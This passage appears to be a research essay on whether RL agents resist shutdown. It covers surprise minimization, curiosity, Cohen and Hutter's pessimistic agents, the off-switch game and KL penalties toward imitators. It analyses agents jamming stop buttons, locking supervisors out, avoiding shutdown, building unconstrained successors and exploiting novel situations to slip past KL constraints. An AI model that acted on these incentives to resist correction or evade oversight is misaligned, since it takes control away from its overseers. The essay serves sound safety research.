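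An appendix explains that the researchers had to stop some of these seemingly self-preserving agents from ending their episodes on purpose. In Doom, SMiRL agents learned to die as soon as possible because a new episode returned them to a similar starting state, so the researchers turned on "god mode", which prevents the player from dying. In Tetris, agents quickly stacked their pieces into a single tower, which lost the game but produced few different boards. The researchers replaced losing with a "soft reset" that empties the board but continues the episode and the density model's record. SMiRL's Tetris agent therefore learned to avoid losing even though losing no longer ended the episode.

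Ending early gives the agent a higher score here because the logarithm of a probability is never positive, so every additional Tetris board lowers the total. A fixed episode length removes this incentive, because the agent is scored on the same number of boards however it plays.

For Doom and the humanoid, the density model uses a normal distribution for each measurement, and the sign of the reward can depend on the units. Up to a constant, the reward for a reading exactly at its average is −log σ, where σ is the standard deviation. If a position has a standard deviation of 0.1 meters, such a reading earns +2.3 points per step, which favors continuing the episode. In centimeters, the same position has a standard deviation of 10 and the reading earns −2.3 points per step, which favors ending the episode.

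The humanoid results are better evidence that minimizing surprise favors staying upright. Berseth and colleagues repeated those tests with episodes of fixed length, so that falling didn't end the episode. The agents still learned to fall less on the cliff and the pedestal, although they had trouble learning on the treadmill. A falling body passes through many irregular positions, which are surprising even if the episode continues.

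### The dark room

The best-known objection to the free energy principle is that an agent that minimizes surprise should find a dark, empty room and stay there. Thornton, the information theorist in the 2012 conversation, argues that this would be the best plan for any agent with no model of what its sensations meant. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has since made the same objection, which *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* recounts in defending the principle.

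Friston replies that the objection confuses two quantities. A dark room minimizes the entropy of sensations, H(s), but the principle concerns average surprise under the agent's own model, H(s|m). Suppose a forest animal expects four kinds of sight, each with probability 0.2475, and expects darkness with probability 0.01. The dark room never changes, so its entropy is zero, but the animal's surprise there is 4.61 at every moment. The forest changes all the time, but the animal's average surprise there is only 1.40, so it leaves the room. Friston explains that animals that live in caves evolved to expect them. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* extends the reply to the body, since natural selection can give animals prior beliefs that make low blood sugar or dehydration surprising.

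The reply works, but it means that survival is explained by the agent's model. Thornton illustrates the problem with four camera robots that all minimize surprise when a patch of pink appears in their view of a football stadium. One crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the patch's edge, another does nothing, and a third wanders off and settles in front of a tartan flag. The fourth recognizes a pink elephant and flees. The robots differ only in how they assign probabilities. Friston answers that evolution, or a designer, would select the robot whose model best fits its environment. He also accepts that part of the argument is a tautology, like the statement that the fittest survive.

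The tautology may do little harm for animals, because natural selection has already removed most of those with fatal expectations. An engineered agent, however, gets its expectations from its designers or its data. *Active inference* (2019), which compares the theory with reinforcement learning, calls these expectations prior preferences and describes them as a target distribution over the outcomes an agent seeks. If designers give a robot a target distribution made up of states in which it is switched on, they have given it the goal of staying on.

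Other researchers explicitly build survival into the agent's reward. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews models that reward an agent for keeping internal variables, such as temperature, within set limits. What such an agent protects depends on the variables its designers choose. A warehouse robot whose only target is a charged battery could stop on command and still meet that target. Such targets can also be too easy to meet. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) studies agents with an action that earns this kind of reward without advancing the task.

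### Dark rooms in practice

SMiRL's agents normally start an episode with no inherited expectations, so Friston's reply doesn't apply to them. In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) later built a world with an empty room and a busy one, where particles moved until the agent froze them. In the larger version, the agent could see only a 5-by-5 patch of a 15-by-15 area. When SMiRL calculated surprise from what the agent could see, the agent often hid in the empty room, the equivalent of a dark room, and left the particles moving.

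Rhinehart and colleagues changed the reward so that it favors keeping the agent's model of the whole world, including parts the agent can't currently see, in a few familiar states. Hiding no longer works, because the agent remains uncertain about particles out of view. It learned to find and freeze the particles, and in a Doom arena it learned to find and shoot monsters.

The researchers warn against using such agents without safeguards. Several robots in one place might learn to trap or disable each other, since each is a source of uncertainty to the others. An agent among living things might trap or destroy them unless it expected cooperation to reduce its uncertainty more. A human supervisor also moves unpredictably, so a robot with this objective could have a reason to shut the supervisor out of its aisle. Doing so would keep the robot running even if it had no preference about being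 switched off.

Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, found that a surprise minimizer stood still in a maze where nothing else moved. In a field of butterflies, it learned to catch them, because a caught butterfly stops moving. A surprise maximizer solved the maze but avoided the butterflies. Their agent chooses between the two objectives before each episode, favoring the one that shifts entropy further from its level under random behavior. It chose to maximize surprise in the maze and to minimize it in Tetris. *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (2021) instead trains one policy to create surprising situations and another to recover from them.

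### A robot that is off is easy to predict

The dark-room objection is stronger for shutdown. A robot that is off doesn't move and its sensors are blank, so its state is among the easiest to predict. Whether a surprise minimizer would avoid shutdown depends on where its expectations come from and whether its surprise is still scored while it is off.

Suppose a warehouse robot has spent 100 steps driving around four aisles, 25 steps in each, when a supervisor switches it off. Its density model counts visits, starting with one imaginary visit to each aisle and one to the off state so that no probability is zero. The first step off has a probability of 1/105 and a surprise of 4.65, compared with 1.40 for another step in an aisle. But each step off makes the next one less surprising. From the 35th step off, being off is less surprising than driving would have been, and after about 100 steps off,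 the total surprise since the shutdown is also lower than if the robot had kept driving.

If the scoring never ends and the discount factor is 0.99, this robot does better by accepting being switched off than by continuing to drive. With a discount factor of 0.9, it does better by continuing to drive, because the surprise of the first few steps outweighs all later surprise. So a more farsighted surprise minimizer can be more willing to be switched off, just as the agent in the maze accepted early surprise for the sake of the safe room.

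The result reverses if the expectations are fixed. If the model always gives the off state a probability of 0.001, every step spent off has a surprise of 6.91, however long the robot has been off. This happens when an agent's density model comes only from logs of running robots, because the agent's own experience of being off never changes the model. If scoring stops at shutdown, familiarity with the off state no longer matters, and the robot has a reason to stay on only if further steps would earn points rather than lose them.

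### Curious agents also stay alive

Agents that seek surprise can show the same behavior. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) rewarded agents for reaching observations that a learned model predicted badly. They ran these agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, without giving them the score. With one version of the method, the agents scored higher than random play in 75 percent of the Atari games.

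The researchers also removed the signal that marks the end of an episode, because an agent can learn how to play from it. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to break bricks, giving the agent 1 point for each step it stays alive is enough to produce a high score. Without the signal, death is just another change of screen, and the agent has reason to avoid it only if what follows is boring.

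The agents still avoided dying, because death returned them to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. In Breakout, the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated as the game goes on. Losing the last life restores the original rows, so the agent stayed alive to keep seeing new patterns.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) examined the same issue in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, using Montezuma's Revenge, a game of many rooms and traps. They argue that if rewards for novelty stop at "game over", the agent may become too cautious to attempt a risky jump toward a secret room. If those rewards continue into the next game, an agent that dies loses only the time it takes to get back. With novelty as their only reward, agents trained the second way explored more rooms, and one of those runs found 21. The novelty reward often spiked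 when the agent lost a life, so dying could be briefly rewarding.

Novelty seeking doesn't always lead to survival. Berseth and colleagues' novelty-seeking humanoids jumped off a cliff, because falling put them in many new positions. In Breakout, novelty seeking favored survival because dying returned the agent to a familiar screen.

An agent can also stay alive to keep its options open. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022) reward agents for the entropy of their future actions and, optionally, of the states that follow. An agent that chooses evenly among nine moves receives a reward of ln 9, or about 2.2, per step, which adds up to about 220 with a discount factor of 0.99. A dead agent can only stay where it is, so it receives nothing. In a simulated arena, the agent wandered widely when it had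 energy but headed straight for food when its energy ran low. The researchers say their framework includes a "survival instinct", the same term that Li and colleagues use for the behavior of pessimistic learners.

This incentive can disappear when a KL penalty replaces the entropy reward. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that an agent rewarded only for staying close to a default policy does not prefer states with more available actions. An agent that copies its default policy has no reason to prefer being alive to being dead, because its penalty is zero in both cases. When it is dead, the penalty is zero because the only action available is the default one.

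Survival is therefore weak evidence of why an agent acts as it does. A surprise minimizer can keep a Tetris board clear because clutter is unfamiliar, a curious agent can keep a Breakout game going because losing returns it to an opening screen it has seen too often, and a pessimistic hopper can stay upright because its data contain no falls. To distinguish these motives, an experimenter has to change what happens after the episode ends. If losing in Breakout led to a level the agent had never seen, a curious agent would have a reason to lose, but one that preferred familiar screens would still have a reason to keep playing.

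## The view that caution about the unknown protects the off switch

A robot that avoids unfamiliar outcomes has a reason not to jam its stop button if nobody has ever jammed it. This is the strongest argument that a drive to stay on-distribution makes agents easier to switch off. Cohen and Hutter (2020) proved a general version in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. They showed that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause a given kind of event if it has never happened before, even if the agent's designers couldn't define that event.

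### An agent that plans for the worst

Cohen and Hutter assume very little about the world. It may change over time, and the agent may never see the same state twice. The agent has a possibly infinite list of *world-models*, each of which gives the probability of the next observation and reward given everything that has happened so far. It assigns each model a starting weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. The true world, μ, must be on the list.

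A number β between 0 and 1 sets the agent's pessimism. The agent collects models, from most to least probable, until their combined probability exceeds β. It then chooses the policy whose worst-case value across those models is highest. Values are discounted returns multiplied by 1 − γ, so they lie between 0 and 1, like the rewards.

Suppose the warehouse robot has three models of the corridor that no robot has entered. The robot gives the first a 90 percent probability, and in it the corridor is worth 0.9. In the second, at 8 percent, the corridor is blocked halfway and worth 0.5. In the third, at 2 percent, the floor collapses and the corridor is worth 0. The long way round is worth 0.6 in all three. With β = 0.5, the robot considers only the first model and enters the corridor. With β = 0.95, it also considers the second, so the corridor's worst-case value is 0.5 and the robot takes the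 long way. With β = 0.99, it considers all three, and the corridor's worst-case value falls to 0.

Such an agent rarely explores, so Cohen and Hutter give it a *mentor*, a person or a trusted policy that can choose actions for it. At each step, the agent randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and calculates the total reward that mentor would get in that world. It defers to the mentor if this total exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero. The real rewards must always stay above some small positive number so that the second condition is met only finitely often.

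In the long run, the agent gets at least as much reward as its mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. It can also do better than the mentor. For example, if heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 1/2, and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

### The rival model that pays nothing

In this theory, an event E is a set of possible histories that each end with an action by the agent. The proof compares the true world μ with an alternative, μ_E, that is identical to μ until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterward. If a program can check for E quickly enough, μ_E is also on the agent's list. Let c_E be the starting weight of μ_E divided by that of μ.

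Until E happens, both models assign the same probability to every observation, so the ratio of their weights stays at c_E. The agent may watch the world for years without becoming more confident that E is harmless.

If the agent assigns μ_E a probability above 1 − β, μ_E must be among the models it considers, because the models left out have a total probability below that. Any policy that would cause E with its next action then has a worst-case value of zero. If some other policy has a worst-case value above zero, the agent follows that policy or defers; otherwise, it defers. In either case, the agent doesn't cause E itself.

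The argument fails only if the weight of μ, and with it the weight of μ_E, drops too far. Misleading observations can lower the weight of the true model, but a standard result about fair bets, Doob's inequality, limits the risk. The probability that the weight ever falls to 1/k of its starting value w(μ) is at most 1/k. With k = c_E w(μ)/(1 − β), this gives the theorem:

P(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/(c_E w(μ)).

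Suppose that c_E is 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, and that the agent starts with half of its belief on the true world. To keep the chance of failure below 1 percent, 1 − β has to be about 4.8 × 10⁻⁹, which means the agent must consider models that cover all but about five billionths of its belief. One half is a high starting weight when the list of models is long, but Cohen and Hutter point out that a period in which the mentor chooses every action could raise the weight greatly.

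One corollary is that the pessimistic agent probably never takes an action that its mentor would never take, which is also the aim of a KL penalty toward an imitator of the mentor. Another, which Cohen and Hutter call "change is useless", is that an event that has never happened probably can't be useful to the agent as a means to reward. In the agent's worst case, jamming the off switch leads to zero reward forever, so doing it protects no future reward. The usual reason for tampering therefore doesn't apply, namely that a robot can't make deliveries once somebody has switched it off.

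### Jamming the button and being switched off

Cohen and Hutter's results are about events in general, so applying them to an off switch takes some further inference. Suppose the event is the warehouse robot jamming its stop button. If nobody has jammed the button before and β is high enough, the robot probably won't be the first to do so.

The protection has two gaps. It covers only the first time an event happens, so it ends if the mentor ever disables the button, even for maintenance. It also covers only actions that cause the event E immediately. Cohen notes on the AI Alignment Forum (michaelcohen, 2020) that "an action that will eventually cause E" is an event too, but one that may be much harder to compute. The theorem might therefore cover jamming the button but not a long plan that ends in jamming it.

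In this theory, caution about the unknown gives a robot no added reason to resist shutdown, even though its first shutdown is as unprecedented as its first act of tampering. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a robot that is off earns nothing, so being off already has the lowest possible value. The rival model in which shutdown leads to zero reward forever adds no further loss. Pessimism can even weaken the incentive to stay on. If the robot expects 0.6 from continuing to run but its worst-case value is 0.4, it loses 0.4 instead of 0.6 by shutting down. The remaining incentive comes from the reward, and its direction depends on the range of rewards.

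The exception is when the robot's most probable model predicts that an engineer will restart it the next morning. Being off then has some value under that model, but a pessimistic robot gives it none because it also considers a model in which nobody restarts it.

The theorem is less helpful when the agent has to carry out the shutdown itself. A language-model assistant may have to call a shutdown tool, and a warehouse robot may have to cut its own motors when it hears a command. The first shutdown would be an unprecedented event caused by the agent, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't do it unless the mentor chooses the action. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in a comment on michaelcohen's post, gives the example of a big red button that the agent never pushes unless it has seen the mentor push it. This caution is reassuring if the button launches something, but it would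 also keep the agent from pressing its own off switch. The mentor could address this by shutting the agent down and restarting it a few times early on, so that shutdown has a precedent.

An agent that can avoid shutdown by familiar means is a harder case. The robot has driven down aisle 3 thousands of times, so doing it again is not unprecedented, even if it takes the robot out of a supervisor's reach. The robot may never have entered aisle 3 while a supervisor was reaching for the button, and a high enough β covers that narrower event. But it may never have stayed where it was while a supervisor reached for the button, either. If the agent considers the rival models for both events, every option has a worst-case value of zero and the mentor decides. At a lower β, the theorem doesn't rule out the robot driving away.

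### How much caution is too much

Shah's main criticism is that a level of pessimism (β) high enough for safety may make the agent always defer to its mentor, which would make it useless. He credits the point to Cohen, who writes that it isn't clear how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that people could trust.

The number of actions the mentor has to choose can grow quickly as c_E shrinks. "The robot's thousandth action" is an event, and the robot causes it whatever it does at that moment. If the robot considers a model in which rewards stop at that action, all its options are worth zero and the mentor has to choose. Suppose the model in which rewards stop at the nth action starts with 1/(2n²) times the weight of the true model, and the true model always holds at least half of the robot's belief. With β set for the earlier example, where c_E was 2⁻²⁰, the mentor chooses at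 least the first 7,240 actions, which take two hours at one action per second. With β set for an event with c_E = 2⁻⁴⁰, the time rises to 86 days, and for one with c_E = 2⁻⁶⁰, to 240 years.

If each extra bit in a model's description halves its weight, 2⁻⁶⁰ corresponds to an event that takes 60 bits to describe, or about eight typed characters. "Tampering with the off switch" probably takes more. These figures depend on the assumed weights, and the theorem gives a sufficient level of pessimism, so a lower one may also be safe. But they support Shah's worry that an agent may not be able to have the guarantee and still be useful.

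Cohen expects much lower values of β to prevent some of the worst behavior. Suppose the agent's reward could be explained either by how satisfied the operators are or by which keys somebody presses on a certain keyboard. An agent that believed the second explanation might seize the keyboard and resist anyone who tried to stop it. A pessimistic agent that considers both explanations would expect little reward from seizing the keyboard, because the operators would be unhappy. β doesn't have to be extreme for this to work, since neither explanation has to be improbable. Cohen and Hutter present this argument as informal and don't claim it is conclusive.

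More training data can allow a pessimistic agent to do more. *Safety cases for Pessimism* describes an agent that can't act because an imagined adversary always has a plausible story in which things end badly. Adding data forces the adversary to accept that some courses of action are fine, which helps with actions that people are willing to demonstrate. But data can't rule out a rival model tied to an event that hasn't happened, so the off switch stays protected and harmless novelties stay forbidden.

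The agent is also far too slow to be practical. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that it is tractable only when its list of models is very simple. To approximate it, Cohen suggests training an adversary to search for a simple model that fits the past but predicts that the agent's plan will go badly. If the adversary failed to find the model in which tampering is disastrous, the guarantee would no longer apply.

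### Golden handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) presents a newer design that replaces the worst case with an ordinary average. The real rewards still lie between 0 and 1, but the agent treats a reward of −L as possible, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying something new and a lot to lose. If its expected value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. Mentors also take over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from them.

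If the agent gives probability p to receiving −L forever, its value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. With L = 1,999, a probability of one in a thousand is enough to make the agent call the mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is at least 2^(K(E)+C), where K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes E and C is a constant, the agent never triggers E before a mentor does. Unlike the earlier theorem, this one has no chance of failure. They also bound how far the agent's performance falls short of its best mentor's.

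Safety can still require a lot of help from mentors. The expected number of steps on which the agent calls in a mentor because expected value is low is at most L ln(1/w(μ))/(1 − γ). With L = 2²⁰, γ = 0.99 and w(μ) = 0.5, this bound is about 73 million, and each additional bit in the description of E doubles it. The actual number could be much smaller. Ebtekar and Cohen note that their agent isn't computable and can't achieve anything new that its mentors can't, even something benign. They hope that neural networks can approximate the agent.

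The larger range of rewards changes how a pessimistic agent values shutdown. In the earlier design nothing is worse than being off, but here −L is much worse. Suppose L is 1,000, and the agent sees a 1 percent chance that its first shutdown leads to −L forever and expects zero otherwise. It then values the shutdown at −10. Ebtekar and Cohen normally assign a reward of zero when a model's rewards stop, but they also describe a version that assigns −L. In that version, an agent that expected its rewards to stop at shutdown would treat being off as the worst possible outcome.

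The safeguard is a mentor who takes control once the agent's expected value falls far enough, and who can then shut it down. Ebtekar and Cohen expect this to be more robust than an off button, because the trigger is inside the agent. But for most of its life the agent plans as if it would never hand over control, so it might use familiar actions to stay away from places where people switch robots off. It might also build a successor without these constraints, which the mentor might be unable to stop.

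All these designs need the agent to recognize unfamiliar situations in time. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proves that agents with a mentor can earn high reward even when some mistakes are permanent. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) tested agents in CoinRun, a platform game in which they often learn the wrong goal. Asking for help improved performance, but agents that relied on their internal state to decide when to ask did so only after making a mistake, which could be too late to stop a robot from jamming its off switch.

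### The off-switch game

Uncertainty about what people want can also give an agent a reason to keep its off switch. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot tries to maximize a person's utility but doesn't know what that utility is. It can act at once and bypass the switch, turn itself off for a utility of zero, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

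*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) explains the game with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, a robot assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks and Alice knows what she wants, she approves whenever the value is positive. That happens 60 percent of the time, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average. Asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, so Rob asks.

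Rob benefits because Alice's answer depends on what the hotel is worth to her. If she rejected 40 percent of proposals at random, asking would be worth only 0.6 × 10 = 6, and Rob would book at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare random rejection to lightning striking the robot. They prove that waiting for a rational person's decision is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

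When the person can make mistakes, the robot weighs its own uncertainty against the person's errors. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so the car shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. Designers can't fix this by making robots as uncertain as possible, because a robot with too little confidence in its estimates is less effective, and the loss in effectiveness grows with the number of options it has.

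Rob averages over Alice's possible preferences, whereas a pessimistic robot would prepare for the worst of them. The table compares the two.

| Rob's choice | Average value, if Alice never errs | Worst case, if Alice never errs | Worst case, if Alice may err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book at once | 10 | −40 | −40 |
| Ask Alice | 18 | 0 | −40 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A Rob that plans for the worst case never books a hotel without asking Alice, so pessimism does protect the off switch in this example. But pessimism gives Rob no reason to prefer asking over doing nothing. If Alice might approve a hotel she would hate, Rob does nothing, which makes Rob safe but useless, much like an agent that always defers.

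The result holds only if doing nothing is a safe outcome. If the hotel is instead certain to be worth between 5 and 60, and Alice might reject it by mistake, then booking at once is worth at least 5, while asking could leave Rob with 0. A Rob who plans for the worst case therefore books without asking. Cohen and Hutter's agent is in a similar position when it has a familiar way to avoid shutdown, because its real rewards are always positive and being off is worth zero.

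### Robots that don't ask

Neth objects that a robot may not value information. The proof that a robot benefits from asking relies on a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, which holds for agents that maximize expected utility and are certain to update their beliefs correctly. Agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes can reasonably refuse free information, because it might mislead them. Engineers may well want to build such cautious agents. Exact updating is also computationally intractable, so a realistic robot would have to allow for mistakes in its own updating.

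He also objects that Alice's answer may not reflect what she wants. She may be lying or deceiving herself, or Rob may mishear her. Suppose Rob is 90 percent sure that she would like the hotel, with its value equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right. If her answer is wrong with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob stops asking once the error rate exceeds about 1.2 percent. In the first example, where Rob was less confident, the threshold is about 31 percent.

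An agent can listen to a person without deferring to them. With an error rate of 2 percent, Rob would lose nothing by hearing Alice's answer, but would make the booking regardless of what she said. This may be reasonable if Rob's beliefs about Alice are reasonable. But the game was supposed to spare designers from specifying a person's preferences exactly, and Neth argues that it leaves them with the equally hard problem of specifying the right starting beliefs about those preferences.

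Even a perfectly rational person may know less than the robot. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows whether the computer's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Legacy code is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, while modern code is worth −5 and 5. If the assistant always asks, the user does best by refusing on version 1.0 and approving on version 2.0, for an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code.

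If the user kept to the same answers, a worst-case assistant would decline to run legacy code, since doing nothing is worth 0 and either running the code or asking could lose 1 point. If it still asked about modern code, the average payoff would be 1.25. Caution would keep the user in control but lower the average payoff by half a point. Garber and colleagues also find that giving the user more information, or the assistant less, can make an assistant that maximizes average payoff defer less often.

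Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study a version in which the robot learns a person's utility from their choices. When the person sometimes makes mistakes, the robot stays under supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about that utility. A model that outputs a single best guess, as standard neural networks do, isn't enough.

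Another criticism, from *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), is that the off-switch game assumes an AI that already tries to maximize a human's utility, which nobody knows how to guarantee. Cohen and Hutter's theorem doesn't need this assumption. Their agent pursues reward, and it remains cautious about tampering for the first time even if the reward is a poor measure of what people want.

Designers could instead write the off switch into the agent's goals. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that a small set of utilities guarantees that an agent accepts human control in a one-step version of Garber and colleagues' game. The paper counts a switch as working if the agent ends up off whenever it waits and the human replies "off". Designers must therefore define which states count as off, whereas Cohen and Hutter wanted an agent that would be safe without such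 definitions.

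## The view that a KL penalty leaves agents free in novel situations

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent is too slow to be practical, but a KL penalty toward a trusted policy takes little computation and serves a similar purpose. It works differently from pessimism around an off switch, because the penalty itself favors neither staying on nor shutting down and preserves whatever tendency the base policy has. If the base policy imitates people, the penalty can also constrain the agent much less when something happens for the first time. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proved in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this is possible even when the people being imitated would never misbehave.

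### What the penalty does to a shutdown choice

The weighting that Lambert derives for single responses also applies to whole trajectories. A trajectory τ is everything the agent does and observes until the end of an episode. Let π₀(τ) be its probability under the base policy and R(τ) its return. If nothing in the world happens by chance, the optimal policy is

π*(τ) = π₀(τ) exp(R(τ)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof. Adding a little probability to a trajectory changes the objective at the rate R(τ) − β log[π(τ)/π₀(τ)] − β. At the optimum, moving probability between trajectories can't help, so this rate is the same for all of them, and solving for π(τ) gives the formula. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution, and according to *Exponential families from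 a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

Suppose a supervisor reaches for the warehouse robot's stop button, and the base policy resists by backing away 1 percent of the time. The table shows how often the optimal policy resists, depending on how the return from resisting compares with the return from complying.

| Return from resisting | Chance of resisting |
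|---|---|
| 5β lower | 0.007% |
| 2β lower | 0.14% |
| Equal | 1% |
| 2β higher | 7% |
| 5β higher | 60% |
| 10β higher | 99.6% |

If all rewards are zero, the robot copies its base policy, so it resists 1 percent of the time. A KL penalty on actions does not give it the kind of motive to survive that Li and colleagues' pessimistic hopper has.

The blog post *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* interprets the base policy as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. Finite evidence never reduces a positive probability to zero, so if the base policy sometimes resists, the optimal policy does too, even when resisting gets a low reward. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that any policy that is less likely than the optimal policy to produce bad outputs has a lower return once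 the penalty is included.

The formula needs a correction when outcomes depend partly on chance, because the agent controls only its actions. Suppose that resisting gains the robot 10β half the time and nothing otherwise. The average gain is 5β, so the robot resists 60 percent of the time. Applying the formula to the lucky and unlucky trajectories separately would give 99 percent, as if the robot could choose whether its resistance succeeded. One commenter on the blog post raised this issue for language models that query a search engine or talk to a person. The reply was to treat the policy as a separate distribution over actions in each state.

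### Why an imitator stays open-minded

In language-model training, the base policy usually comes from a model trained to predict what people write. Such a model gives some probability to behavior people would never show.

Suppose the warehouse's human operators would never jam the stop button, but an imitator of them gives jamming a probability of 1 in 1,000. The KL divergence from the operators to the imitator is only 0.001 nats (the unit of divergence when using natural logarithms). An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the operators, because the agent sometimes does something they never do. Cohen and colleagues point out that training an imitator normally ensures only that the divergence from the people to the imitator is small. A limit on the agent's divergence from the imitator therefore doesn't limit its divergence from the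 people.

More data can correct the imitator in familiar situations, but the imitator has little basis for ruling anything out in new ones. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal Bayesian imitator whose models include every computable way the people it imitates might behave. A model with a program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, and the imitator predicts by taking a weighted average of the models' predictions. This method, called Solomonoff induction, gives simpler explanations more initial weight, so the imitator is especially unlikely to rule out simple behavior.

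### The cost of switching after something new

Let E be an event that has never happened before, and let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes or recognizes x. Cohen and colleagues' theorem concerns the moment when E first happens. For any target value v below the best achievable, there is a policy whose value exceeds v and whose total divergence from the imitator, from then on, is less than

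K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d bits.

U is the agent's utility function, ξ is the probability the imitator assigned to the history so far, and d is a small constant. A bit is about 0.69 nats. Adding up rewards takes a very short program, so K(U) is small for a reward-seeking agent. K(vξ) is the length of a number that determines when the program can stop searching for a good policy. This term is harder to interpret, but adjusting v can make it smaller.

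The proof pairs each model ν on the imitator's list with a model ν′ that makes the same predictions until E happens, then predicts that the people will act like near-perfect reward maximizers. The program for ν′ is at most Δ bits longer than the program for ν, where Δ is the bound, so ν′ starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of ν. Because the two models agree until E, earlier observations don't change the ratio of their weights. When E happens, at least a fraction 2^−Δ of the imitator's belief is therefore on models that predict reward maximization. The imitator then gives each sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward-maximizing policy gives it, which keeps the divergence below Δ bits.

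Cohen and Hutter's theorem uses a similar rival model, which gives a pessimistic agent a reason to avoid causing E. An agent with a KL penalty can instead exploit the imitator's rival models to maximize reward after E, because those models make that behavior look like something people might do.

Suppose that Δ is 30 bits. The switch then adds at most 20.8 nats of KL divergence over the agent's whole future, or about 0.00002 nats per action if the agent acts a million times after E. An agent with a fixed limit on its total divergence could copy the imitator until E happens, which adds no divergence, and still have the whole limit available for the switch. If the agent instead faces a penalty of β per nat, switching is worthwhile whenever it raises the return by more than 20.8β.

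The bound doesn't depend on how much data the imitator has seen. More data uses up the simplest unprecedented events, but Cohen and colleagues prove that others remain. As time passes, the complexity of the simplest event yet to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, after 900,000 steps, the warehouse robot's millionth step is still an unprecedented event that is easy to describe. They compare this to the development of self-driving cars, where companies keep encountering new road conditions despite their enormous datasets.

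The theorem shows that the KL penalty for near-optimal behavior can be small, but not that this behavior is harmful. Cohen and colleagues rely on separate arguments that an agent's most reliable way to get near-maximal reward may be to take control of the reward from people. If shutting down on request earned the most reward, the same theorem would imply that the penalty for shutting down could be small too.

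### Novelty as an opportunity

The formula for the optimal policy also shows how much a situation is worth to the agent. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that the penalized objective equals β log Z minus β times the divergence from π*, where Z is the average of exp(R/β) under the base policy. The divergence is at least zero, so the best achievable value is β log Z.

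Suppose that β is 1 and that one action earns 5 points while all others earn nothing. In a familiar situation where people take that action 1 percent of the time, the situation is worth 0.9 points to the agent. In an unfamiliar one where the imitator cannot predict what people would do and gives the action a 25 percent chance, it is worth 3.6 points. The unfamiliar situation is worth more because the agent incurs a smaller KL penalty for pursuing the same rewards.

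An agent with a KL penalty can thus benefit from novelty, whereas an agent with an on-distribution drive would avoid it. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that waits for an unprecedented event, but under the formula, it might also seek one out. If an ordinary left turn takes the warehouse robot into a corridor nobody has ever entered, the turn incurs almost no penalty and the robot has more freedom there.

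The first time anyone reaches for the stop button could be a novel situation. If the imitator has no data on similar moments, it spreads its probability over stopping, driving on and backing away, and the agent can then choose whichever earns the most reward while incurring little KL penalty. The penalty doesn't give the agent a reason to stay on, but it lets the reward determine the choice at a moment when the designers may have counted on the base policy to do so.

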